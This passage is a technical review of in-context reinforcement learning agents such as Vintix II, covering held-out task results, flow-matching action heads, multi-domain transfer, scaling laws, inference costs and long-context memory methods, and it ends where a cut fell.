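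Starting with an empty context, Vintix improved over repeated episodes and nearly matched the demonstrators on its training tasks. It also adapted to changes in gravity, viscosity and industrial settings, although more slowly or with slightly lower final scores. It usually failed on significantly new tasks. It reached 47% of the demonstrator's score at unlocking a door with the robot arm, but did no better than random at picking objects from a bin.

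Vintix II expands the data to 209 training tasks in ten domains, with 3.8 million episodes and 709.7 million transitions. It also replaces Algorithm Distillation with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. Polubarov and colleagues again used noise distillation, but they labelled every state with the action the demonstrator would have taken without noise. These labels stand in for the best actions, so they are only as good as the demonstrators.

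The model has 928 million parameters and a context of 4,096 transitions in random order. Each transition contains an observation, an action and a reward. Polubarov and colleagues left out the next observation because including it made no difference to performance. This is surprising for a model that should learn unfamiliar tasks, because in a shuffled record the next observation is the most direct evidence of what an action does. Perhaps the model only needed to recognise the task in most of their tests.

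### How the flow-matching head produces an action

Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle by steering left (−1) or right (+1), and the demonstrator does each half the time. Vintix was trained to minimise squared error, so its best prediction is the average, 0, which sends the car straight into the obstacle. Predicting a bell curve centred on the average has much the same problem. Vintix II instead uses flow matching, which trains the last part of the network, the action head, to turn random noise into actions like the demonstrator's.

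In training, the transformer first summarises the current observation and the context as a vector h. The program draws a noise vector x₀ with as many numbers as the action, picks a random time t between 0 and 1, and finds the point that lies a fraction t of the way from the noise to the demonstrator's action a*:

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · a*

The head receives h, x_t and t and predicts a velocity v, meaning the direction and speed in which the point should move. Its loss is

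‖ v − (a* − x₀) ‖²

If the demonstrator's action is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25, the point is at −0.1 and the correct velocity is 1.2. Moving at that velocity for the remaining 0.75 of the time leads to 0.8.

At test time there is no demonstrator's action to aim for, so the program draws new noise and moves it along the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1 in 32 steps. Each step uses the average of the velocities at its start and its estimated end. The final point is the action. In the steering example, a perfectly trained head would move negative noise to −1 and positive noise to +1, so the car would go left half the time, right half the time and never straight ahead.

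Drawing actions this way preserves the Decision-Pretrained Transformer's method of exploring. Polubarov and colleagues drew 100 actions for the same observation with 0, 10, 100 and 500 demonstrator transitions in the context, and the actions became steadily less varied as the number of transitions increased. This is consistent with posterior sampling, but any model whose predictions of the demonstrator's choice became more certain would show the same pattern.

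To test the head itself, they trained single-domain models with either a flow-matching head or a bell-curve head. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, the cold-start score on held-out heating and cooling tasks was 0.90 with flow matching and 0.40 with the bell curve. Flow matching made no difference from a cold start on unseen robot-arm and human-body tasks, where both heads scored close to 0, and it did slightly worse on industrial control.

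### Results on held-out tasks

Polubarov and colleagues normalise each return R as

score = (R − R_random) / (R_demonstrator − R_random)

In the robot-arm task of locking a door, random play earns a return of 119 and the demonstrator earns 832, so a return of 547 scores 0.6. A negative score means the model did worse than random play. The domain scores below are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. In the prompted tests, the context held up to 2,500 of the demonstrator's transitions.

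| Domain | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | Cold start | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, driving | 17 | 4 new road layouts | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| MuJoCo, locomotion and similar problems | 11 | The same tasks with altered gravity or viscosity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ControlGym, control of physical systems | 9 | 2 variants of training systems, 1 new system | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Industrial-Benchmark, simulated industrial control | 16 | 5 higher values of one setting | 0.98 | 0.96 |
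| SinerGym, heating and cooling | 22 | 11 tasks in the same buildings, with a different climate | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| CityLearn, energy use in buildings | 20 | 4 tasks from later months | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Kinetix, 2D physics puzzles | 42 | 6 new puzzles | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Meta-World, robot arm | 45 | 5 new manipulation tasks | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| HumEnv, simulated human body | 12 | 3 new poses or movements | 0.09 | 0.07 |
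| Bi-DexHands, two robot hands | 15 | 5 new manipulation tasks | −0.43 | 0.07 |

The official total of 46 held-out tasks excludes the MuJoCo variants. Of those 46 tasks, 26 change a setting, layout, month or climate in a familiar kind of task, and 20 are new. From a cold start, the model scored at least 0.78 in every domain that mainly tests altered versions of familiar tasks, but at most 0.23 in the domains of new tasks. It also scored about 0.85 from a cold start on Meta-World's training tasks with new goal positions, which is another change of parameters.

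Results for individual tasks fit this pattern. The model fully solved only one new Kinetix puzzle, which involves an arm, and three of the puzzles it was trained on also had arms. On Meta-World, the model given demonstrations performed nearly as well as the demonstrator at locking a door, unlocking a door and inserting a hand, but no better than random at picking from a bin or closing a box.

Polubarov and colleagues note that the model does about as well from a cold start as with a prompt in eight of the ten domains. In two of those eight, Kinetix and HumEnv, it does badly either way. HumEnv is also a poor test of generalisation because the model scored close to 0 on some of its training tasks, such as doing a headstand.

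### What the scores leave out

In some domains, a score near 1 is easy to get. ControlGym's returns are negative costs, and random play can have extremely low returns. In one aircraft task, the demonstrator's return is −0.5 and random play's is −67,000, so a policy with a return of −670 would score 0.99 despite having 1,340 times the demonstrator's cost. The interquartile mean also hides a failure on the domain's one new system, a simulation of Schrödinger's equation. The model scored −4.5 there from a cold start, though it scored 1.0 with demonstrations.

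In MetaDrive, three driving policies supplied the demonstrations for all the maps. A model that had learned to imitate them in training could drive on a new layout without learning anything from its context. In MuJoCo, changing the physics made the demonstrator easier to match. The pole-balancing demonstrator earned 1,000 under the original physics but only 222 under the altered physics, apparently because nobody had retrained it. A model that copied this demonstrator and ignored the change could therefore still score close to 1.

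The high scores in MuJoCo may also reflect the model's use of different encoders for different formats. The 11 MuJoCo tasks have at least nine different combinations of observation and action sizes, so the choice of encoder often identifies the task. All 45 Meta-World training tasks share one format, so the model has to work out the task from its context. CityLearn's score of 0.78 may be better than it looks, because its demonstrator was a solver that calculated the optimal plan for each month.

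Comparisons with other models have similar limits. Polubarov and colleagues compared Vintix with Vintix II at matched size on all ten domains. From a cold start, Vintix scored 0.04 on SinerGym and 0.01 on CityLearn, far below Vintix II, but it did about as well on MetaDrive, ControlGym and MuJoCo, so those three domains do little to distinguish the models. Vintix II differs from Vintix in its labels, its action head and the way it uses context, so the comparison also cannot show which change mattered.

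On Meta-World's five new tasks, the prompted Vintix II scored 8.2% higher than REGENT, a model that retrieves relevant demonstrations while it acts. REGENT's score came from the REGENT paper, which used weaker demonstrators for some tasks and let the goal move between episodes. Polubarov and colleagues did not compare Vintix II with RL² or AMAGO because those methods train by acting. The results therefore don't show whether training by imitation or by reward works better across domains.

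### Whether training on several domains helps any one of them

A model could cover ten domains by learning ten separate skills. To test whether training on all ten improves performance on each, Polubarov and colleagues trained a separate model on each of three domains. Each had the same architecture as the ten-domain model and the same amount of data from its domain. The scores on held-out tasks were as follows.

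| Domain | Cold start, one domain | Cold start, ten domains | Prompted, one domain | Prompted, ten domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial-Benchmark | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Meta-World | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| SinerGym | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Meta-World clearly benefited from training on ten domains. The other differences are too small to mean much, especially as the ten-domain model's SinerGym scores are about 0.05 lower in another of the researchers' tables. The ten-domain model saw the same amount of robot-arm data as the single-domain model, but its shared transformer also trained on the other domains, so it had far more training overall. The Meta-World gain could come from this longer training and not from anything specific the model learned from the other domains. Removing one domain at a time would show whether the robot hands helped the robot arm more than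 the heating systems did.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *One for All*, offer a theory of when one set of weights can serve several domains. They construct a transformer in which each layer updates the estimated value v of a state s:

v_new(s) = v(s) + α · Σ_j [ r_j + γ · v(s_{j+1}) − v(s_j) ] · κ(s_j, s)

The bracket measures how much better step j of the context turned out than the current estimate predicted. κ measures how similar s_j is to s, so a surprising result changes the estimates for similar states most. α is the step size and γ is the discount factor. States and rewards come from the context, while the weights contain only the update rule and κ. One transformer can therefore handle tasks with different values, as long as the same measure of similarity suits them all. When He and colleagues applied a model trained on one domain to others, they linked its successes and failures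 to how well its settings for κ suited those domains.

The theory gives a reason to expect some sharing, but it covers only part of the problem, because the transformer estimates how good a fixed policy is and does not choose actions. The "domains" in the experiments are also separate Meta-World tasks that all have the same format, such as placing an object on a shelf and sliding a plate.

Other recent evidence comes from language and vision models that learn by updating their weights, so it bears only indirectly on in-context agents. *Gym-V* (2026) tests whether training on one category of visual task helps with others. It reports that training on broad categories transferred well, while training on geometry transferred least and made performance worse on some other tasks. In multi-turn games, training on one game usually did little for another, and training on FrozenLake could harm performance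 on 2048. The paper attributes the worst cases to training that can teach a default strategy that works in one domain but is wrong in another.

Interference also depends on the domain. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, and found that training on other domains hurt mathematics and science more than logic and puzzles. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that language-model agents transferred better after training in environments with richer observations and more complex planning. Adding small amounts of irrelevant information to the observations also made the agents more robust in unseen domains, which suggests that some details of the training data matter as much as the number of domains.

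Mixing action formats can also help. In *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent that could choose among several kinds of action learned faster and performed better by the end of training than agents limited to one kind. The researchers attribute this to being able to choose the format that suits the situation, which is a different benefit from transferring knowledge between formats.

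### Entering a domain with an unfamiliar format

Models like Vintix II cannot yet perform tasks whose input and output format was not in their training data. One of the five held-out Bi-DexHands tasks, passing an object from one hand to the other, has 398 readings and 40 action values, a combination that appears in none of the training tasks. The model had no encoder or decoder for this format, so Polubarov and colleagues could not run the test and recorded a score of 0. Engineers would have to train a new encoder and decoder on new data for the model to work on such a task.

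There is some evidence that a different design could overcome this limit. After their experiment on scrambled images, Kirsch and colleagues trained a transformer only on tasks with a simulated four-legged "ant". According to He and colleagues, it could then adapt in context to a reaching arm, a running cheetah and a cart that balances a pole. These bodies have different numbers of joints and sensors, so a fixed set of weights can sometimes work with a new format. But they are all simulated mechanical systems, and they have far more in common with one another than a robot arm has with a heating system.

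## Whether larger networks bring predictable gains

Polubarov and colleagues report the main results of Vintix II for a single network of 928 million parameters, so those results can't show whether a larger network would have done better on the new robot-arm tasks. The researchers call for thorough studies of scaling laws for such models. *Meta-DT* (2024), an earlier paper on adapting to new tasks from offline data, had already listed very large networks and large, diverse datasets among the obstacles to a scaling law for agents.

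### In-context agents trained at several sizes

AdA still comes closest to a scaling law, with a roughly straight line between network size and return on held-out tasks across seven sizes, although nobody used the line to forecast a larger run. Lin and colleagues found that success on two unseen games rose across three sizes of ORBIT. Other work from 2025 and 2026 also compares sizes, but none has published a fitted formula for return on held-out tasks. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* offers a possible template because it fits language models' performance to computation and context together, and also tests the fit on amounts of each that it had left out.

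In *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models*, Kulak (2026) trained a transformer called LDM-v0 at four sizes, from 32 to 736 million parameters. It learned from the training records of about 4,000 conventional agents in some 3,000 public environments, including robot control, trading and video games. Every step in the records has a label, as in OmniRL's data. Here the label is the action the fully trained agent would have taken. Kulak counted the environments in which LDM-v0 scored at least 80%, on a scale where 0% is the source agent's return early in training and 100% is its return at the end.

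The count rose substantially up to 308 million parameters and then levelled off. The plateau may not be a real limit, because a lack of GPU memory forced the largest model to train with batches of 384 sequences, while the others used 1,024. A bigger problem is that all the test environments were also in the training data, so the larger models may have memorised more policies. Each test started from an empty context and kept the record through ten episodes, but Kulak reports the average over those episodes, not the change from the first to the last, so the results don't show whether the models improved during a test.

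Pokémon battles offer a different test, because each opponent is new. In *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 15, 50 and 200 million parameters on records of human games. A player sees only part of the opposing team, so the network has to infer the rest of the team and the opponent's habits from the battle so far. Larger networks played better when they were trained to imitate the human players. Training on reward produced stronger players overall, but the benefit of size was less clear.

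The amount of data seems to have mattered more than network size. The 200-million-parameter agent trained on about 950,000 human trajectories had an estimated 41–58% chance of beating a random human opponent, depending on the version of the game. Grigsby and colleagues then added games between their own agents until they had about 5 million trajectories, and networks of the same size reached 64–80%. They also changed the training loss, so the extra data may not account for the whole gain.

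Increasing a network's size can make the context less important. *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several ways of adapting a world model to the current environment, using a family of simulated cheetahs and walkers. The choice of method made no difference in the smallest networks, which learned too little, or in the largest, which could represent every environment without information from the context. A larger network may therefore score higher on a limited set of tasks while adapting less.

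Network depth, at least, does not determine whether in-context learning appears. In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, networks with 5, 10 and 60 attention layers, each trained on 20,000 tasks, all estimated values on unseen tasks more accurately as their context grew. However, they only evaluated a fixed policy and never chose actions.

### How much data the language-model ratio would call for

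Vintix II treats each transition as one token. Its dataset has 709.7 million transitions, so the ratio of data to parameters is

709.7 million / 928 million ≈ 0.76

compared with about 20 for language models. Polubarov and colleagues draw attention to this gap. Closing it would take

20 × 928 million ≈ 18.6 billion transitions

which is 26 times the present dataset. Alternatively, one could keep the data and shrink the network to about 35 million parameters.

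Other agents have very different ratios. In the table, each dataset counts once, however often the model trained on it, and AdA's figure is the number of steps played in training. OmniRL's figure covers the first training stage that Wang and colleagues describe.

| Model | Parameters | Transitions | Transitions per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon agent, human games only | 200 million | 38 million | 0.19 |
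| Vintix | 300 million | 223 million | 0.74 |
| Vintix II | 928 million | 710 million | 0.76 |
| LDM-v0, largest | 736 million | 9.3 billion | 13 |
| LDM-v0, main model | 308 million | 9.3 billion | 30 |
| OmniRL | 44 million | 6.1 billion | 140 |
| AdA | 353 million | 100 billion | 280 |
| Algorithm Distillation on XLand-100B | 25 million | 113 billion | 4,500 |

LDM-v0's gains stopped between 30 and 13 transitions per parameter, where the language-model rule would predict problems, but the batch size also changed, so this is weak evidence that the rule applies here. Across the table, the ratio of transitions to parameters is a poor predictor of how well a model adapts. Algorithm Distillation on XLand-100B had by far the most data per parameter but improved only modestly on unseen tasks.

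One reason is that "token" can mean either a position the network processes or a unit of information, which coincide in text. Hoffmann and colleagues' calculation counts positions, because their number determines how much compute training takes. By this definition, a Vintix II transition is one token even if its observation contains 679 numbers. If tokens are meant to measure information, each number should perhaps count as one. Vintix II averages 26 numbers per transition, so it would then already have 20 tokens per parameter.

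Language models also have more targets to predict, because every token in a text is a new one. In Vintix II, all the positions in a context of 4,096 transitions predict the same target, the demonstrator's action for the current observation. A long context thus provides plenty of evidence about the task but only one label.

Repetition complicates the count further. Vintix II trained on batches of 64 sequences, or about 262,000 transitions per update, so after about 2,700 updates it had drawn as many transitions as its dataset contains. Any longer run reuses them. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) cites language-model research in which up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text. Reuse may do less harm in Vintix II, because a transition can reappear in a new sample with a different query, but no experiment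 has compared repeated and fresh transitions for such a model.

New transitions may also add very little, because two consecutive readings from a walking robot are almost the same, whereas the next word of a text is often hard to guess. Collecting 18.6 billion transitions from Vintix II's existing 209 tasks would give about 89 million per task without adding any tasks. Such a dataset might help the model match its demonstrators more closely, but OmniRL's results suggest that adapting to new tasks depends more on how many different tasks the data covers.

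### Size laws for agents that do not adapt

Researchers have fitted proper scaling laws to agents that learn a task in their weights. Pearce and colleagues used 8.6 years of recorded human play from the video game Bleeding Edge. They trained transformers either to predict the player's next action (behaviour cloning, or plain imitation) or to predict the next image (a world model). Their fits predict loss, not return, and give the best network size N and amount of data D for a computation budget C:

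N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^(1−a)

Dividing D by N gives D/N ∝ C^(1−2a). The best ratio of data to parameters stays constant only if a is one half, which is roughly its value for language models. As the compute budget grows, the ratio falls if a is larger than one half and rises if it is smaller.

| Model | Tokens per image | Fitted a | Growth in best network size for 10 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
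| World model | 256 | 0.49 | 3.1 times |
| World model | 540 | 0.62 | 4.2 times |
| Imitation | 540 | 0.32 | 2.1 times |
| Imitation | 1 | 0.66 | 4.6 times |

So the exponent depends on how a model encodes images, even with the same game and the same players. It also depends on the fitting method. For the imitator with one token per image, a second method gave an exponent of 0.47 instead of 0.66. With a thousand times the computation, the best network would be 26 times larger at 0.47 and 95 times larger at 0.66. Vintix II also uses one token per step, but these results don't show which exponent would suit it.

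Pearce and colleagues defend the use of loss by re-analysing an earlier study of imitation in Atari games and NetHack. In every game, lower loss went with higher return, with a correlation stronger than −0.94, as long as the model saw each data point only once. This is good evidence for ordinary imitation, but the recordings came from skilled policies that did not change, so the imitator had no learning process to reproduce. In the slot-machine example, all the extra coins came from the last 1% of the possible fall in loss, which a correlation measured on experts would not reveal.

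Gains are hard to predict for agents trained on reward, mainly because return does not rise smoothly. In 2023 Hilton, Tang and Schulman got around this in *Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with a measure called intrinsic performance. Zheng and colleagues describe it as the least training computation that any agent needs to match a given agent's return. For example, if an agent needs at least 10^15 operations of training to average 12 points in a game, every agent that averages 12 points has an intrinsic performance of 10^15, however much computation its own training used. The measure helps in choosing a network size for a given compute budget, but it can't forecast return, because the computation needed for a given return is known only after an agent has reached it.

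*How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey, reports that the exponents from that study range from 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the task, and that the best networks were orders of magnitude smaller than those used to generate text or images. It also describes Jones's 2021 experiments with AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing itself. In the game of Hex, each increase in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. This scaling law covers tasks of growing complexity, much like the extra dimension that Meulemans and colleagues wanted, but it applies to a single family of games with one obvious measure of complexity.

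The 2026 study by Zheng and colleagues goes furthest in checking forecasts. Their fits for Elo score, with C in arithmetic operations, are

Starpilot: Elo = 241 · log₁₀ C − 3186

Craftax: Elo = 224 · log₁₀ C − 1987

An agent with a 241-point lead outscores the other agent on about 80% of levels, so each tenfold increase in computation should produce an agent that beats its predecessor about 80% of the time in Starpilot and 78% of the time in Craftax. The best network size, measured by the computation the network uses on each frame, grew as C^0.44 in Starpilot and C^0.43 in Craftax. The researchers also forecast the best size for a compute budget ten times larger than any they had fitted. Their forecasts were 31% too high in Starpilot and 3% too high in Craftax, but neither error reduced performance much.

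Although the exponents for the two games are almost equal, the best Starpilot network at 10^18 operations used about 14 times as much computation per frame as the best Craftax network. The two games' results would therefore imply different sizes for a single agent trained on both.

Forecasts for a hundredfold larger budget were about 80 Elo points too high in both games. In Craftax, the final tenfold increase added about 123 points, roughly half of what the formula predicts, so the trend may be starting to flatten. The resulting agent, trained on 135 billion frames, still earned 54.0% of the possible reward. The best previously published agent earned 20.6% after training on 4 billion frames.

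Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes*, reported that larger networks also helped agents learn many Atari games from recorded play. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) found that an agent for 26 Atari games improved as the number of specialised modules grew, at least within a certain range. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, argue that such results concern the ability to do more tasks, not necessarily harder ones. They asked whether more data and larger networks also help with tasks that require long chains of decisions.

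### Errors that build up over long horizons

Park and colleagues tested four standard offline methods on four difficult simulated robot tasks, including moving eight cubes into place and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. They generated up to a billion transitions for each task, about a thousand times as many as usual, and removed other sources of difficulty such as camera images and unfamiliar goals. No method solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely on the eight cubes. Success rates often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew.

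They then enlarged the networks of one method about 35-fold, to 591 million parameters. This helped on some tasks, but success often stopped rising and sometimes fell. A lack of data may not explain this, because success also levelled off with the standard network, which had about 60 transitions per parameter. The enlarged network had fewer than two.

Park and colleagues blame the way value learners set their own targets. Like AMAGO's critic, they aim for the reward plus their own estimate for the next state, discounted by γ, a practice known as bootstrapping. If every estimate adds an error b in the same direction, the value of a state H steps from the goal is off by

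b · (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(H−1))

When γ = 1, this equals H times b. A language model's targets are words that people wrote, so its prediction errors never affect later targets during training.

A small test task makes the effect visible. A "combination lock" has a row of states with two buttons in each. The correct button moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Park and colleagues compared this one-step target with one that adds up the recorded rewards for n steps before it uses the critic's estimate Q:

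y_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^(n−1) r_{t+n−1} + γ^n · Q(s_{t+n})

In a lock with 4,096 states, an error passes through 64 estimates to get back to the start when n = 64, compared with 4,096 for one-step targets. The correct answer is the same in both cases. As the locks got longer, performance fell faster with one-step targets, and their value estimates were less accurate.

The same change substantially improved the results on the robot tasks. The researchers' own method, SHARSA, also shortens the policy's horizon by having one part of the agent pick a nearby subgoal and another work out how to reach it. SHARSA scaled best overall and made progress on the hardest tasks with networks of the original size. But longer sums of rewards reflect how well the recorded behaviour did over those n steps, so if that behaviour was poor, the target is lower than what a better agent could achieve.

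This matters for in-context agents because their horizon has to span several episodes. Park and colleagues did not test adaptation, so their experiments don't show that AMAGO or similar agents hit this limit, but the mechanism is the same. Imitation avoids bootstrapping altogether, but plain imitation was one of the four methods that failed on the eight cubes.

### Attention that collapses in larger critics

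In transformers, attention can also become too concentrated as the network grows. *TQL* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) trained transformer critics with 0.4, 1, 7 and 26 million parameters on robot tasks from the same benchmark. On a set of tasks with two cubes, the average success rate fell from 46% with the smallest critic to 6% with the largest. Larger critics put nearly all their attention on a few tokens, and a slight change in an action could sharply change the value they estimated for it.

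The spread of attention can be measured by its entropy. If a token gives the other tokens attention weights A_1 to A_n, which add up to 1, the entropy is

H = − Σ_j A_j log A_j

For 40 tokens this is 3.7 when attention is spread evenly and 0 when it all goes to one token. TQL sets a target H̄ and adds two terms to the usual critic loss, averaged over the layers:

− α · H and α · (H − H̄)

The first term trains the network's weights by rewarding wider attention, with strength α. The second term adjusts α, raising it when the entropy is below the target and lowering it when the entropy is above. Each layer has its own α, as does the token used for the critic's final estimate.

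With this control, performance improved by 43% from the smallest critic to the largest, while the earlier methods in the comparison got worse by 10.6% on average. Removing the entropy terms from the largest critic substantially reduced performance, so the collapse is probably a cause of the poor results. Across 25 tasks, TQL succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 34% for the best earlier method.

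Even with this remedy, TQL struggles with long tasks, averaging 67% with two cubes but only 7% with three. At 26 million parameters, its critic is still small next to LDM-v0 or Vintix II. The critic's tokens are the separate numbers in one state and one action, not a history of past transitions. AMAGO also needed a fix for extreme attention scores, so the problem extends beyond TQL's setting. But neither project has shown that critics keep improving at hundreds of millions of parameters.

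AdA suggests that a large network can also be made trainable by having it first imitate a smaller trained agent. The Pokémon results also fit the view that imitation gains more reliably from size. Agents trained by imitation may still need reward to surpass their teachers, and the problems with value learning would then return.

### Size against speed

A larger network also takes longer to choose an action. A transformer performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. When it handles one token at a time, the slowest part is usually reading the weights from memory. If a computer reads B bytes per second, each parameter takes two bytes, and the agent must act f times a second with k passes through the network per action, the number of parameters can be at most

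N = B / (2 · f · k)

If a robot acts 50 times a second and its on-board computer reads 200 billion bytes per second, its network can have at most 2 billion parameters with one pass per action. The limit drops to about 120 million if the network writes out 17 joint commands one after another, as a model with Gato's format would for a simulated humanoid. A language model that wrote 200 tokens of reasoning before each action could have only 10 million parameters. Reed and colleagues kept Gato to about 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a real robot arm in real time.

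Design choices can matter more than the parameter count. LDM-v0 keeps its history in order and packs each step into one token. As long as the history fits in its context, it can store its earlier calculations and process only the newest step, which takes about 0.6 billion operations per action for the 308-million-parameter model. Storing those calculations takes memory, which becomes a problem with long histories.

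Vintix II places the current observation ahead of the shuffled context. A new observation therefore changes the calculation for every transition that follows it, and the model has to process all 4,096 again:

2 × 928 million × 4,096 ≈ 7.6 trillion operations per action

At 50 actions per second, that is 380 trillion operations per second, a load suited to a data-centre GPU rather than a small computer on a robot. The flow-matching head is much smaller than the transformer, but it must then be evaluated 64 times in sequence, twice for each of its 32 steps.

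Speed also limits training when an agent learns from reward, because the agent must act billions of times before it performs well. In AdA, the computation for choosing an action grew much faster with network size than the computation for learning from it. Imitation on recorded data doesn't require the network to act during training, so engineers can train a large network offline and then train a smaller, faster one to copy it. They can also have a large network plan several actions at once, though it then reacts later to surprises. These limits don't matter for a controller that adjusts a building's energy use once an hour, so its network could be thousands of times larger than any that a walking robot could run.

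## Whether a model can explore and remember over a long learning process

A larger network cannot use experience that its context no longer holds. Each learning history in XLand-100B has 121,856 transitions, but the models Nikulin and colleagues trained on the dataset had contexts of at most 4,096 tokens. They encoded each transition as one token, so the longest context covered about 3.4% of a history, or roughly 90 of its 2,700 episodes. With separate tokens for observations, actions and rewards, it would have covered 1.1%.

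### What a longer context costs

Full attention over n positions takes about n²/2 comparisons in each layer, or 8.4 million for 4,096 positions. A whole XLand-100B history is 30 times as long and takes 7.4 billion comparisons, 885 times as many. An agent can store its earlier calculations, as LDM-v0 does, but the memory they need keeps growing. A transformer with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per token would need about 12 gigabytes to store them for one such history.

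These computing demands had hardly begun to matter at the context lengths Nikulin and colleagues tried. One pass through the data on eight H100 GPUs took 15 hours with a context of 1,024 and 11.5 hours with 4,096, though testing time rose from 20 to 50 minutes. They could probably have used a somewhat longer context, but not one 30 times as long.

The usual way around the context limit is to skip episodes. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* kept between one episode in four and one in ten. Fitting an XLand-100B history into 4,096 tokens would mean keeping one in 30. Suppose a source algorithm searches a room by trying a different square in each episode. The full history shows that it never returns to a square that gave no reward. One episode in 30 includes too few of the failures to reveal this rule, so the algorithm's eventual success seems unrelated to the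 earlier episodes.

### Replacing the record with a running summary

A state-space model avoids the growing store by carrying a fixed-length list of numbers, h, from step to step. In its simplest form, it computes

h_k = A · h_{k−1} + B · x_k and y_k = C · h_k

where x_k is the new input, y_k is the output, and A, B and C are learned. Each step costs the same however long the history is. If h were a single number and A were 0.9, only 0.5% of an input's contribution would remain after 50 steps. With A at 0.999, 95% would remain. Mamba, a recent model of this kind, adjusts such coefficients to each input, so it can hold on to some inputs and let others fade.

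The Mamba study compared Mamba with a transformer of similar size (6 to 14 million parameters) on four simulated control problems. Mamba did better on all four, by a small margin for a reaching arm and a running cheetah, and by a larger one for a pushing arm and an ant that had to find the right direction. Context length mattered most for the cheetah, which had to match a hidden speed and learned only when the context held the entire thinned-out history. The reaching arm learned faster with a shorter context.

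The cheetah models were trained on only 15 speeds, and each environment had ten test tasks, so the evidence for Mamba over transformers is modest. Mamba's fixed-length summary must also discard detail, which could hurt it in tasks that require recalling one event exactly.

### Training on contexts of 64,000 steps

Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues (2024), in *ReLIC*, kept full attention and trained on reward instead of recorded histories. Their agent is a simulated robot with a head camera in an unfamiliar house. In each episode it starts from a random place and has up to 500 steps to find a small object, such as a bowl or an apple. The program places the objects at random in each layout and leaves them there between episodes, so the agent can't rely on apples being in the kitchen and has to remember what it has seen.

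Long contexts make this kind of training slow because PPO, the method ReLIC uses, needs fresh experience for every update. If 32 copies of the agent each had to fill a context of 4,096 steps before every update, the 50,000 updates that such navigation tasks typically need would take more than 6 billion steps. ReLIC therefore updates the weights after every 256 steps. Each partial update uses the whole context so far as input but trains only on the newest 256 actions. A final update trains on all 4,096 actions.

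The other change concerns attention. Attention weights normally add up to 1, so a network must attend to something even when its past camera images contain nothing useful. ReLIC adds an extra learned entry with score s₀, so the weight on position j becomes

exp(s_j) / ( exp(s₀) + Σ_i exp(s_i) )

The main model sets the content of the extra entry to zero, so any weight on it adds nothing to the output. Suppose 1,000 uninformative images all have a score of 0. Ordinary attention would output their average, but if the extra entry's score, s₀, is 10, the images together get only about 4% of the weight.

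Both changes were important in tests on smaller houses. With partial updates, success rose by 25 percentage points over repeated episodes, compared with only 5 without them. With the extra attention entry, success reached 90% after 200 million training steps, compared with under 40% without it.

In unseen houses, ReLIC's success rate rose from 23% in the first episode to 43% after 15 episodes. A model trained for longer on 4,096-step contexts still worked at 32,000 steps, succeeding more than 55% of the time after 80 episodes. A separate model trained with 64,000-step contexts, about half the length of one XLand-100B history, kept improving over 175 episodes.

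The ability to adapt also appeared late in training. Between 262 and 367 million training steps, success in the first episode rose by 2 percentage points, while success after 15 episodes rose by 10. Researchers who stopped training early could easily conclude that an agent like this does not learn in context.

None of the comparison agents improved with experience, but one of them could look back only about 1,000 steps, because training became unstable with more. That agent used the same type of transformer as AdA, whose scores did rise with longer memory. ReLIC's task is also fairly narrow. The agent has to learn where things are in each new house, but the 20 types of object and the way to search for them stay the same. ReLIC's results are therefore good evidence of long memory but weaker evidence of learning an unfamiliar task.

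### Looking up old experience

An agent can also keep its history outside the network and fetch only the parts it needs. Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, split past episodes into short pieces and stored each one under a vector that summarises it. At test time, a program compares the agent's recent transitions with the stored pieces and ranks them by

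similarity + α · (return of the episode that the piece came from)

where α sets how much past success counts. The best pieces then enter the network through extra attention layers. A piece includes what happened after the matching moment, so an agent at a familiar junction can retrieve the route that led to the goal. BERT, an ordinary language model with no training on these tasks, worked about as well for producing the vectors as a model trained on them.

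With a context of 50 transitions, the retrieval model beat Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which had contexts of 200 to 2,000 steps, on three sizes of Dark Room. Its return was close to the best possible on the 10 × 10 grid but not on the larger ones. In randomly generated mazes, it was the only method that improved over 30 episodes, though its return reached only about 0.4 in new mazes, compared with 0.65 in training mazes.

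In robot control and the Procgen video games, however, no method got better from one episode to the next, although retrieval raised average scores on held-out tasks. A network must learn how to use what it remembers before better memory can help. Schmied and colleagues suggest that there were too few training tasks for such complex environments, and that models trained to predict actions cannot tell good examples from bad ones.

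### Recurrent Algorithm Distillation

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues described Recurrent Algorithm Distillation, which stores up to K recent transitions exactly in a working memory and summarizes everything older in a long-term memory of a few latent tokens. A latent token is a vector the same size as an ordinary token, but its content is learned and does not correspond to any single event. The network that chooses actions reads both memories.

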